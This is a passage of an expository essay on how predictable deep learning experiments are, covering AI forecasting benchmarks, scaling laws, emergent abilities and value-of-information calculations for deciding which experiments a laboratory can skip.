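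R² also depends on how much the outcomes vary. Suppose the outcomes of ordinary ideas had a standard deviation 20% smaller than these did, while Opus 5.5's errors stayed the same size. The variance would fall from 1 to 0.64 and the unexplained part would stay at 0.51, so R² would drop to about 0.2 even though the forecasts were just as accurate in absolute terms. An R² from this artificial mix therefore shouldn't be applied to a laboratory's ordinary work.

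The average hides the difference between large effects and surprising ones, as two of the ideas show. In a contest to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, Fable 5.1 suggested giving the program, as an input, whether the giver's name was known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, and the actual gain was 2.75σ, presumably because a request has a known giver only if someone sent a pizza. In a contest to identify dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra suggested limiting the size of the initial classifier's weights much more strongly, and expected this to do harm. Opus 5.5 agreed and predicted a loss of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1σ.

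Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they couldn't estimate a noise floor, and even a perfect forecaster might have an R² well below 1. They did check how much results varied between implementations, a source of noise that the TasteVal estimate leaves out. Two models separately implemented the same 66 ideas, and 58 pairs of results were within 0.25σ of each other. In several of the other eight, the description left important choices open, so the two models in effect ran different experiments.

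### What earlier records add

Researchers inside a laboratory can consult results that outsiders never see. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much this helps in predicting the results of new experiments. Their log contains 2,653 experiments in nine settings, which cover training language models from scratch, training them further and making them run faster. The experiments took about 172,000 hours on H100 chips, or 65 hours each on average. The forecaster, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, predicted the gain from each change with and without records of earlier experiments.

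Records from the same setting made predictions much more accurate. Wang's team scored how well the predicted order of the experiments matched the actual order, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, and the average score across five settings rose from 0.51 to 0.77. For one small language model, 320 earlier records reduced the average error on 160 new experiments by 31%. In a setting where a larger model learned to write code, even 34 records reduced the average error from 6.0 to 4.2 percentage points. Two standard statistical methods used the same records and did worse in every setting.

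Access to the records improved predictions much more than extra thinking did. Without them, setting Opus 5 to think as hard as possible on the small language model raised its match with the actual order only from 0.61 to 0.65. With the records and the least thinking, it scored 0.89. Wang and colleagues also tested 13 AI models, and the worst with records did better than the best without them. This supports Sourbut's view that judgement comes largely from seeing how experiments turn out.

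Records from other settings helped much less. They improved the predicted order from 0.63 to 0.73 on average but reduced the size of the errors by only 7%. They can also lead to wrong predictions. In one case, a statistical method predicted that a change involving the Muon optimizer would improve a language model, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The model already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Opus 5, without any records, predicted the loss almost exactly.

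Someone outside a laboratory might therefore reasonably be astonished by a result that the people with access to its log thought likely.

Every record in this log includes a measured gain, so runs that crashed before producing a score are presumably missing. All the experiments in a setting also start from the same baseline. In an ordinary project, researchers usually build on their latest success, so a forecaster has to predict how a new change will interact with the earlier ones. The results of Wang and colleagues don't cover such predictions.

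### Crashes and timeouts

In some logs, most programs never produce a valid score. For *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected programs that AI agents had written for 17 Kaggle competitions. They trained a small language model (4 billion parameters) on 497,056 of these programs and the output each had printed when it ran. The model then predicted the output of 1,700 new programs for the same competitions from their code, including error messages and scores.

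The trained model's predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of the programs, according to another AI model, compared with 41.1% for the best untrained model. The trained model also predicted whether a program would finish normally and, if not, what type of error would stop it.

| Outcome | Share of training log | Share of test programs | Outcome type predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished normally | 40.7% | 30.9% | 95.6% |
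| Crashed | 52.3% | 64.4% | 83.7% |
| Timed out or interrupted | 7.0% | 4.8% | 61.7% |

The test programs crashed more often than those in the log. Ko's team balanced the test set across competitions, stages of the agents' work, and fast and slow runs. Balancing fast and slow runs may explain part of the difference, because failing programs usually crash within seconds. If we weight the last column by the shares in the log, the overall accuracy rises only from 86.4% to 87.0%. Timeouts were hardest to predict, because the model had to estimate a program's running time from its code and the size of its data.

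Ko and colleagues report the only result here that puts an upper limit on a surprise rate. Their model assigned a probability to each of 82 possible outcomes (a normal finish and 81 types of error) and predicted the most probable one. The predicted outcome will almost always have had a probability above 10%, so when the actual outcome had less than 10%, the prediction was almost always wrong. The model's predictions were wrong for 13.6% of the test programs. If a surprise is an outcome given less than 10%, at most about 14% of the outcomes can have been surprises. The true rate is probably lower, because the model must sometimes have given the actual outcome more than 10% and still predicted another.

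However, a researcher would learn little about deep learning from most of these surprises. A program usually crashes because of a coding mistake, such as a misspelt name, which someone can often fix in minutes. Including crashes still changes the surprise rate considerably. Suppose 41 of 100 programs finish, four of their scores surprise the forecaster, and the forecaster expected all the crashes and timeouts. The surprise rate is then 4% across all runs but about 10% across the runs that produced a score.

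The model's predicted score came within 5% of the actual score for 78.1% of the programs that had one. Always predicting the median score for the same competition and stage of work achieved this for 55.2%. As in TasteVal, many scores are close to what one would expect without reading the experiment, so the 78.1% figure overstates the model's skill.

Before testing the model, Ko's team discarded a fifth of the roughly 757,000 runs in the log as repeats of the same program. Repeats are usually the easiest runs to predict, so the model would probably have done better on the full log. The team also removed about 13,000 runs with unclear scores and 11,500 that the agents' overall deadline had cut short. The model did much worse on three competitions it had never seen, where its match with real output fell to 53.3%, though the best untrained model reached only 42.1%.

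### From prediction error to a surprise rate

An average error can't be converted into a surprise rate without knowing how the errors are distributed. If the errors behind TasteVal's average of about 0.41 follow a bell curve, about 5% of them are larger than a typical earlier change in score, and almost none are more than twice that change. But Jaffe and Sherburn count every error above 2 as 2, so the average would be the same if the forecasts were perfect 80% of the time and wrong by more than twice a typical change the rest of the time. The share of such large misses could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. The cap is sensible for comparing models, but it removes information about large misses that a count of surprises would need.

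The log tests support the narrower claim that AI models can predict many routine outcomes better than simple rules can. They also show that a forecaster needs records from the same kind of work to do this well. They don't measure how often results surprise human experts, since none of the four studies asked people to forecast the logged experiments. In TasteVal, experts proposed some of the experiments, but only AI models predicted the scores. The experts tested by Wen and colleagues did poorly, but their result doesn't provide this rate either, because choosing between two methods from short summaries is different from predicting the next run in one's own project.

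All these tests also involve predicting a score that someone had already planned to measure, so they would miss a surprise like emergent misalignment, which researchers found by asking questions they hadn't planned.

A better test would need only a small change to existing ones. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions of the results. If human and AI researchers gave a 90% interval before every run, including those that later crashed, the log would show how often each was surprised and how wide their intervals were. The experiment after each surprise would show whether it had changed what they did.

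## Whether predictability holds for larger runs and new ideas

The logged experiments that AI models predicted fairly well were mostly small and used familiar methods. TasteVal gave each attempt a single H100, and Bansal's team stopped every run after 15 minutes. A laboratory's most expensive decisions are about training runs thousands of times larger, and some of its most valuable ones may be about untried ideas. The surprise rate in small, familiar experiments could greatly underestimate how often these larger runs and new ideas produce surprises.

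### Scaling laws

A language model's loss is its average surprisal for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers usually measure it in nats (units based on natural logarithms) rather than bits, so a loss of 3.0 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, showed that loss falls smoothly as a power of the computing used in training:

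L(C) = (C₀/C)^α,

where C is the amount of compute, C₀ is a constant and α is about 0.054 if researchers divide the compute well between model size and data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all later studies using this formula found an α of about 0.05.

Multiplying the compute by k multiplies the loss by k^−α. If a small model has a loss of 3.0 and α is 0.054, the forecast loss is 3.0 × 10^−0.054 = 2.65 with ten times the compute and 2.07 with 1,000 times.

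The formula can't hold forever, because its loss falls towards zero and no model can predict every word people write. Many researchers therefore add a floor, the irreducible loss, and apply the power law only to the part above it. That part falls faster, with an exponent of about 0.154 in one of the fits the 2026 survey lists. The table compares the two formulas for the same small model, with an assumed floor of 1.7.

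| Compute, relative to the small model | Forecast without a floor | Forecast with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.42 | 1.85 |

A researcher with results only up to ten times the compute could hardly tell which of the two formulas was right, but their predictions differ widely at a million times. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down at very large sizes, where their formula for compute contradicted their formula for data. They couldn't say exactly where, because small changes in the exponents moved the point a lot.

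The best-known advance forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code. It did this by fitting a formula that included a minimum loss to results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems in the HumanEval test. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

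OpenAI made these forecasts before it knew the results, but it gave no prediction intervals, so we can't say how large an error would have been surprising. A company also has more reason to publish a successful forecast than a failed one. OpenAI had trained the smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, so the forecasts' success doesn't show that anyone can predict how well a new method will work at that size.

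A smooth scaling law can also lead to bad decisions. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.71, so a laboratory with 1,000 times the compute should train a model 135 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow at the same rate, which makes the model only 32 times as large and leaves more compute for data. Laboratories that followed the first rule had trained their models on too little data. Other researchers later traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and how carefully to tune models of each size.

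### Extrapolation from very small models

Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that poor tuning is the main reason scaling laws have seemed unreliable in small models. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they couldn't fit a reliable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

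Small models need more attempts because fewer settings suit them. About 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts on the larger model therefore have a 73% chance of including a good one, but the smaller model needs 16 attempts for the same chance. A new idea that fails with four settings on a tiny model may have failed only because the settings were bad.

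Results from even well-tuned small models are a poor basis for predicting very large ones. The team fitted the same kind of law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fitted laws agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because their estimates of the floor varied widely. Extrapolating to models ten times larger worked much better.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues also used their method to test whether a Transformer's normalization layers (which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range) should go before or after each block. The field took nearly three years to settle on putting them before. The team reached the same answer with models of at most 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five runs at a billion parameters, but they knew the accepted answer when they started. Their fitted laws also left some doubt about larger sizes. The rejected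 design would eventually win if each design had its own floor, but not if both had the same one.

New ideas are hard to judge from small runs because a small difference in scaling exponents can make the better method at small scale the worse one at large scale. Suppose a new method lowers a small model's loss by 3%, but its loss falls with compute C as C^−0.045, while the standard method's falls as C^−0.050. The new method's advantage disappears once compute has grown about 440-fold, and beyond that it is worse. A forecaster could correctly predict the result of every small run and still choose the wrong method for the large one.

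### Performance on particular tasks

People who use a language model care about what it can do, and its loss is only an indirect guide to that. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. On 18 of them (39%), scores followed a smooth, predictable trend as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores either got worse, rose and then fell, jumped late, varied erratically or showed no clear trend.

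The team got the 39% by judging how well curves fitted results that were already known, so it isn't the success rate of actual forecasts. A task without a trend may be easy to predict if every model scores close to chance, and a smooth curve may stop being smooth just beyond the largest model tested. Still, the figure shows that a forecaster who assumes smooth improvement on every task will often be wrong.

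The trend can also depend on how researchers test the models. A second study included ten of the tasks, and three of them followed different trends there. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, and the two studies differed in details such as the number of possible answers. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the second study seemed to show no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

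Changing the training data makes forecasts harder still. Researchers can compare two network designs by their loss when the data stay the same, because models with equal loss then tend to have similar abilities. This no longer holds when the data differ. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two training sets on one task and found that the one that looked better depended on the text they used to measure the loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues therefore recommend their method for changes to the model but not to the data. This is a serious gap because choosing data is a large part of building a language model.

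### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On tasks such as arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or chance as models grew and then rose sharply. If such jumps were common, a low surprise rate in small models would be weak evidence that a larger run will go as expected.

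Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
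|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |

As runs get larger, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the jump. A model that is right 0.1% of the time will probably get none of 100 questions right, so it will look unable to do the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, an earlier OpenAI family, using multiplication and addition problems. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at claims of emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of these claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores, and at most five of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed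 any sign of emergence. The 92% is weak evidence by itself, because those two scores may be the most widely used. The results from LaMDA, a Google model, are more convincing, because its jumps disappeared when the team rescored the same tasks with a measure that gives partial credit.

Others have since found jumps in performance that remain when a different measure is used. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with up to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On four of the sets, which covered school mathematics and exams, every model scored at chance until its training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The team found the same turning point on the two sets of exam questions when they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

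Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, the partial-credit measure from the LaMDA test, which adds up squared errors in the model's probabilities. This score improved even before the turning point, but they argue that such an improvement doesn't always mean the model has got better at the task. With four options, a model that gives 100% to a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Both give the right answer an average probability of 25%, so the second model scores better only because it isn't overconfident.

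*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. So all-or-nothing scoring probably explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. A curve that looks smooth in full could still have been hard to predict from its first few points. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss performed alike whatever their size, so a forecaster could use one model past the turning point to predict how others with the same loss would perform. But a forecaster who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had no trend to follow.

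The same training run can be expected on one measure and surprising on another. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a new model will get each token right 93% to 97% of the time, and the result is 95%. For answers ten tokens long, that range corresponds to 48% to 74% of answers being entirely right. The forecaster may regard the run as routine, while a colleague who saw the share of correct answers stay near zero in smaller models is astonished. Anyone who reports a surprise rate should therefore say which measure it uses. If the rate is used to decide whether to skip a run, it should use the measure that the decision depends on. For example, if users need correct sums, that measure is the share of sums that are entirely right, because getting four digits out of five right is of little use to them.

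### New ideas

TasteVal's log contains little that is truly new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature for earlier versions of 540 final submissions by AI researchers, 30 from each of 18 models. It then sorted them into four classes: following an existing recipe, combining published components, substantially changing a component, or including a component that didn't exist in the literature. None of the submissions was in the last class, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs, including failed ones. The human experts hadn't invented any components either. They had combined published components in 72% of their submissions and substantially changed a component in 8%.

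If the 540 submissions were a random and independent sample, the true share of inventions would almost certainly be below 0.6%. Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasts on experiments from the same log, so those experiments probably included few or no inventions. The accuracy of the forecasts is therefore almost no evidence of how well anyone could predict the results of a new kind of network.

That may matter less than it seems, because the best submissions in TasteVal did well without new components, and AI companies might also make much of their progress by combining and tuning existing ones. But familiar components can still produce surprises. The experiments that revealed grokking and emergent misalignment both used standard networks and training methods, so they would probably have been in one of the less novel classes.

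New work often lacks an agreed measure of success too. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of this on four of their tasks by hiding the scoring function and the validation data, and telling the models only that a hidden score existed. They defined a model's efficiency as the compute the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. Efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5.

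Efficiency roughly halved for both models, but four tasks are too few to be sure that it really fell. The 95% interval for Opus 5.0 runs from 19% to 104% of its normal efficiency, and the one for Opus 4.5 from 13% to 110%. The experts could also see their scores, so the comparison was unfair to the models.

Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5 couldn't see the hidden test, so both nearly always made their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. A forecaster relying on a test like these could predict its score correctly and still be wrong about whether the idea worked. The forecasting tests avoided this problem because the forecaster always knew which score to predict.

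### How skipping changes the surprise rate

Once a laboratory starts skipping predictable experiments, its recorded surprise rate covers a different mix of work and can rise even if its forecaster gets no worse. Suppose the laboratory plans 1,000 experiments and the forecaster gives a 90% interval for each. For 700 familiar experiments the intervals are the right width, so 10% of the results would fall outside them. For 300 unfamiliar ones the forecaster is overconfident and makes the intervals half as wide as they should be, so 41% would fall outside. The surprise rate for all 1,000 would be about 19%, but if the laboratory skips the familiar experiments, its recorded rate would be 41%.

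In general, let s be the rate for all planned experiments, k the share that the laboratory skips, and s₀ the rate that the skipped experiments would have had. The rate for the rest is then

(s − k·s₀)/(1 − k),

which here is (0.193 − 0.7 × 0.10)/0.3 = 41%. The higher rate doesn't show that skipping was a mistake. To judge that, the laboratory needs to know s₀ and what the missed surprises would have cost, but it has stopped collecting the results that would reveal s₀.

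The recorded rate doesn't always rise. A forecaster who was calibrated on both kinds of work would miss 10% of results before and after the change. With yes-or-no outcomes, the rate can even fall. Suppose a calibrated forecaster is 98% sure of the result in 70 experiments and 60% sure in 30. Under a 10% cut-off, only the first 70 can produce a surprise, so skipping them reduces the rate from 1.4% to zero. But the remaining 30 are harder to predict and more informative, with an average surprisal of 0.97 bits, compared with 0.39 for the full 100.

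Skipping experiments can also make the forecaster worse, because the forecaster sees fewer results. Wang and colleagues simulated eight rounds of research on a small language model. In each round, the forecaster received 16 new ideas and chose three experiments, for a total of 24. The best gain was 15.8% larger when the forecaster started with 244 records from the same setting than when it started with none, and 11.6% larger when the 244 records came from other settings. The results from the 24 experiments evidently didn't make up for the missing records.

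Past records are less useful for forecasting results in new settings. Records from other settings did little to reduce the errors in the forecasts by Wang's team, and the benefit varied across the five small language models it tested this way. For Nanochat, the records reduced the average error by only 3%, leaving it about three times as large as for any other model. For another model, they increased the error by 8%. All five had fewer than 200 million parameters and learned by predicting the next token, so a new kind of model could differ from those in the records much more than these five differed from each other.

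This creates a risk for a laboratory that skips experiments for a long time. As its methods change and its records go out of date, its forecasts for "familiar" work may get worse without anyone noticing. Running a random sample of the skipped experiments would help, but a small sample detects changes slowly. Suppose the laboratory runs 35 of the 700 experiments it would otherwise skip. If the forecaster is still calibrated, three or four results should fall outside the 90% intervals. If the true miss rate has doubled to 20%, about seven should, but a calibrated forecaster would also miss seven or more about 6% of the time.

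## When a low rate of surprise justifies skipping an experiment

The third view of surprise in deep learning is that the rate of surprise matters only together with the harm a missed surprise would do, so even an exact rate isn't enough to decide whether to skip an experiment. A 1% chance of missing a surprise hardly matters if the mistake would waste an afternoon's computing, but it matters a great deal if it would ruin a training run that takes months. Two researchers might therefore agree on how often deep learning surprises experts but disagree about whether to run a particular experiment, or the reverse.

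### The value of information

Decision theorists worked out how to make this comparison in the 1960s. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School showed in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) how to calculate what an experiment is worth before paying for it. Ronald Howard of Stanford developed the idea in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. The value of information is how much better a decision will turn out, on average, if the person making it learns something first. If a is the action, θ the unknown fact and u(a, θ) the payoff, then

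value = E[max over a of u(a, θ)] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)].

The first term is the average payoff for someone who learns θ and then chooses. The second is the best average payoff for someone who must choose without knowing θ. If the same action is best whatever θ is, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing.

Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract. Its cost could be anything from 0 to 1, in some unit of money, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an average profit of about 0.28. Learning its cost in advance would raise that average by only 0.01, whereas learning the lowest rival bid would double it. Similarly, a researcher may have no idea how an experiment will turn out and still have little reason to run it, because knowing the result would barely improve their decisions.

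For an experiment, the formula reduces to a simple rule. Suppose that a team will act on its forecast if it skips the run. Let p be the chance of a decision-changing surprise, and let L be the loss from acting on the forecast in that case, compared with what the team would have done if it had known the result. If there is no such surprise, the team does the same thing with or without the run, so the run gains nothing. The value of the run is therefore p × L. If c is the cost of running the experiment and waiting for the result, the team should run it when

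p × L > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

### A threshold in GPU-hours

A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip that most laboratories use to train neural networks. Suppose an experiment needs 60 GPU-hours, and the team loses the equivalent of another 40 while it waits for the result, because some of its chips do less useful work. The total is 100 GPU-hours. If the forecast is wrong in a way that matters, the team will waste 3,000 GPU-hours before it finds out. The threshold is then 100/3,000, or 3.3%.

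If the surprise rate is 5% and every surprise would change the decision, skipping the experiment has an expected loss of 0.05 × 3,000 = 150 GPU-hours, so the team should run it. But many surprises don't change the decision. If only one in five would, the relevant rate is 1% and the expected loss is 30 GPU-hours, so the team should skip the experiment.

The threshold depends heavily on how soon the team would discover its mistake. If the next planned experiment would reveal it after only 500 wasted GPU-hours, the threshold rises to 20%. The threshold also rises if the team loses more GPU-hours by waiting. A team of very fast AI researchers might lose 440 rather than 40, which would put the threshold at about 17%.

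The run is worth 150 GPU-hours only if it would always reveal the surprise. A single noisy run might reveal it only 60% of the time, which would reduce its value to 90 GPU-hours, less than the 100 it uses. Repeating the run with several random seeds would make the result more reliable but use more GPU-hours.

### Precautions

Sometimes a team can protect itself against a surprise without finding out whether it will happen. In a standard example from *The Value of Information in War*, a 10% chance of heavy rain threatens a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella has an expected loss of $50. If an umbrella costs $20, a person who can't see a forecast should buy one. A perfect forecast would let them buy it only when rain was coming, for an average of $2. The forecast is therefore worth $18 to them, not $50, because without it they would spend $20 on an umbrella rather than risk the suit.

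Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, apply this reasoning to code. An AI agent wants to change one program, which may break other programs that depend on it. It can leave each of these alone, update it in advance, or pay for a test to see whether the change would break it. To estimate the probability β that a program will break, the team samples many predictions from a trained model and counts how often the program is among the broken ones. If a test costs k, an update costs a and a broken program costs d, the agent should test when

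k + βa < min(a, βd).

The left side is the cost of testing first and updating only if necessary, and the right side is the cost of the better choice without a test.

With a test cost of 100, an update cost of 1,000 and damage of 4,000, testing is worthwhile when β is between 3.3% and 90%. Below 3.3%, the agent should do nothing. Above 90%, it should update the program without testing, since the test would almost certainly confirm what it already expects. The lower limit equals the experiment's threshold because discovering the problem avoids 4,000 in damage but still requires an update costing 1,000, for a net gain of 3,000.

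Su and colleagues study changes to ordinary software, not training runs, but the same cost comparison applies to both. For example, a deep learning team can save a copy of its network before making a risky change and restore it if something goes wrong. If saving and restoring the copy costs less than an experiment and would prevent all the damage, the experiment isn't worth running, however high the surprise rate, unless the team would learn something else from it.

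### Rare but very costly surprises

The calculation so far allows for only one size of loss. If an experiment could produce several different surprises, the team should add up their expected losses. Suppose there is still a 1% chance of losing 3,000 GPU-hours, but also a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing a discovery worth 200,000 GPU-hours, such as one that would cut the compute for a million-GPU-hour training run by 20%. The expected loss rises from 30 to 230 GPU-hours, and the team should run the experiment after all.

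The decision depends on the second term, which the team knows least about. Running the experiment is worth its cost only if the chance of the large loss is above 70/200,000, or about 1 in 2,900. Few researchers could say whether the chance of an unusual discovery is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000, so most can't tell from this calculation whether to skip the run.

This reasoning can be abused, because anyone can justify any experiment by imagining a large enough loss. One safeguard is to ask whether the rare discovery is specific to this experiment. If every run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning up something worth 200,000, so does the run that would replace it. Suppose the replacement costs the same but also has a 30% chance of a decision-changing surprise worth 3,000. Its expected value is 900 + 200 = 1,100, compared with 230 for the predictable run. A team with enough chips should do both, but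 a team that can only do one should skip the predictable run, even though it is worth more than it costs.

The rare loss matters more when a particular decision depends on the result. A harmful side effect is much more dangerous in a model that millions of people will use than in one that nobody will release. GPU-hours are also a poor measure of harm to users, and a laboratory might reasonably refuse to skip some safety tests however low the surprise rate is.

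### Chains of skipped experiments

A small risk adds up when a team skips many experiments in a row. If each has a chance p of hiding a decision-changing surprise and the errors are independent, the chance of missing none in n skipped experiments is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 20 experiments each have an independent 5% chance of a surprising result, the chance of no surprises is about 36%, so a team that skips all 20 will probably miss at least one. If the chance is 1% for each experiment, the chance of no surprises rises to about 82%.

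Skipping 20 experiments can still be worthwhile, even if a 1% chance of a mistake on each gives the team an 18% chance of making at least one. If the losses simply add up, the expected loss is 20 × 30 = 600 GPU-hours, and skipping the experiments saves 2,000, so the team saves 1,400 GPU-hours on average.

The losses may not simply add up, though, because researchers usually build each step on the last. Suppose that after each of the 20 experiments, the team does 300 GPU-hours of further work that relies on the result. If the team misses a surprise, that work and all later work are wasted until a test reveals the problem. Suppose also that the team can test the combined result of several steps in 100 GPU-hours, and that this test always reveals any problem. The table gives the average total GPU-hours spent on testing and wasted work.

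| Policy | 1% chance of a surprise at each step | 5% chance at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 20 experiments | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Skip them and test once at the end | 692 | 2,443 |
| Skip them and test after every five steps | 578 | 1,242 |

At 5%, skipping all tests until the end uses more resources than running every experiment. Testing after every five steps uses the fewest in both columns, because it limits how far the team can build on a mistake. Real combined tests would do somewhat worse, since one change can hide the damage from another, and the team has to work out which step caused a problem.

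### Forecasts that share a cause

The 36% and 82% come from treating forecast errors as independent. But many forecasts may rely on the same assumption, such as that a baseline has no bugs or that a method will work on a new kind of data. If one AI model makes all of a laboratory's forecasts, any gap in its knowledge can affect all of them.

In the extreme case, all 20 forecasts depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance of missing no surprises is then 95%, compared with 36% if the errors are independent, but in the other 5% of cases all 20 forecasts are wrong. The average number of missed surprises is one either way, while the chance of missing five or more rises from about 0.3% to 5%. A laboratory that could recover from one mistake but not 20 should prefer independent errors.

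A shared cause also makes a single experiment more valuable. If the assumption has only a 1% chance of being wrong, skipping any one experiment has an expected loss of 30 GPU-hours, less than the 100 needed to run it, so a team that applied the rule to each experiment separately would skip all 20. But one run that tests the assumption protects all 20 decisions, which saves an expected 0.01 × 20 × 3,000 = 600 GPU-hours. The team should run one experiment and, if the result is as expected, skip the other 19.

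Su and colleagues allow for this by updating their other forecasts after every test. Suppose that in 95 of 100 sampled predictions nothing breaks, and in the other five, programs A, B and C all break together. If a test shows that A still works, the agent discards those five predictions, and the estimated risk for B and C falls from 5% to zero. If A breaks, their estimated risk rises to 100%. A hundred samples can't justify such certainty. The method also can't account for a shared cause unless the model's predictions include it.

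### Skipping only when the forecast is reliable

A laboratory can run some of its experiments and skip others. Suppose it plans 1,000 experiments, with the same compute per experiment and the same loss per missed surprise as before, and 4% of them would produce a decision-changing surprise. That is above the 3.3% threshold, so if the laboratory couldn't tell which experiments were more likely to produce one, it should run them all, using 100,000 GPU-hours. Skipping them all would lose 120,000 GPU-hours on average.

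Now suppose a forecaster can identify 600 experiments with a surprise rate of only 0.5%, leaving 400 with a rate of 9.25%. If the laboratory runs the 400 and skips the 600, it uses 40,000 GPU-hours and loses about 9,000 to three missed surprises. The total of 49,000 is less than half of what running all 1,000 would use. A laboratory can therefore skip many experiments even when the average rate of surprise is high, provided the surprises are concentrated in experiments that the forecaster knows to be uncertain.

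This works only if the forecaster's confidence is justified. If the true rate among the 600 were 5%, the laboratory would lose 90,000 GPU-hours to save 60,000. It should therefore check the forecaster's confident predictions against actual results, separately for each kind of work, before relying on them. In the Kaggle tests by Bansal and colleagues, forecasts by Opus 5.5 accounted for 94% of the variance in one competition and 39% in another. Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accounted for between 2% and 81%, depending on the competition.

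Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can already help researchers prioritise ideas but can't yet replace the experiments. That is a fair conclusion about the average idea. But skipping only some experiments requires forecasters to know which of their predictions are reliable. The test can't show whether they do, because their forecasts didn't include probabilities.

The share of wrong forecasts may also overstate the harm from skipping experiments. Many of the ideas in the same test changed the score by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and all five models predicted the direction more accurately once the team left those ideas out. Getting the direction of such a small change wrong usually does the team little harm.

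### Training AI systems to decide what to skip

A proposal to skip experiments in this way appears in an exchange on AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's shortform, a page for brief posts on the online forum LessWrong. The exchange began with a much stronger claim in another user's comment, *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*. The commenter suggested that the very best researchers may have about ten times as much research taste as those at the 90th percentile, despite having almost the same brains and experience, and that AI systems could therefore improve far beyond the human range. With enough taste, the commenter wrote, "you don't need to do experiments at all", because the results of earlier experiments would be enough to design the next system.

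Greenblatt's reply was more cautious. He suggested training AI systems to predict experimental results, using those predictions to estimate the value of information, and skipping experiments whose results were certain. He thought this was promising because it is very hard to train people on the results of tens of thousands of experiments, while AI systems would get fairly clean feedback from them. He had no strong view on how much the returns from improving AI would increase with better research taste.

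The tenfold difference is only the commenter's impression, and some famous researchers may have been lucky as well as skilled. It is also doubtful that better taste could eliminate the need for experiments. The comment defines taste roughly as how much a researcher learns per experiment, so a researcher with ten times as much taste would need 100 experiments instead of 1,000, and one with 1,000 times as much would still need one. A researcher would need none only if earlier results already contained the answer.

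Greenblatt's version avoids this problem and has some experimental support, since Wang and colleagues found that records of similar experiments made AI forecasts much more accurate. The difficulty is how "certain" the AI system would have to be. If a run takes 100 GPU-hours and skipping it could lose 200,000, a team should skip it only if the chance of that loss is below 0.05%. An AI system would need an enormous number of results to show that this level of confidence was justified.

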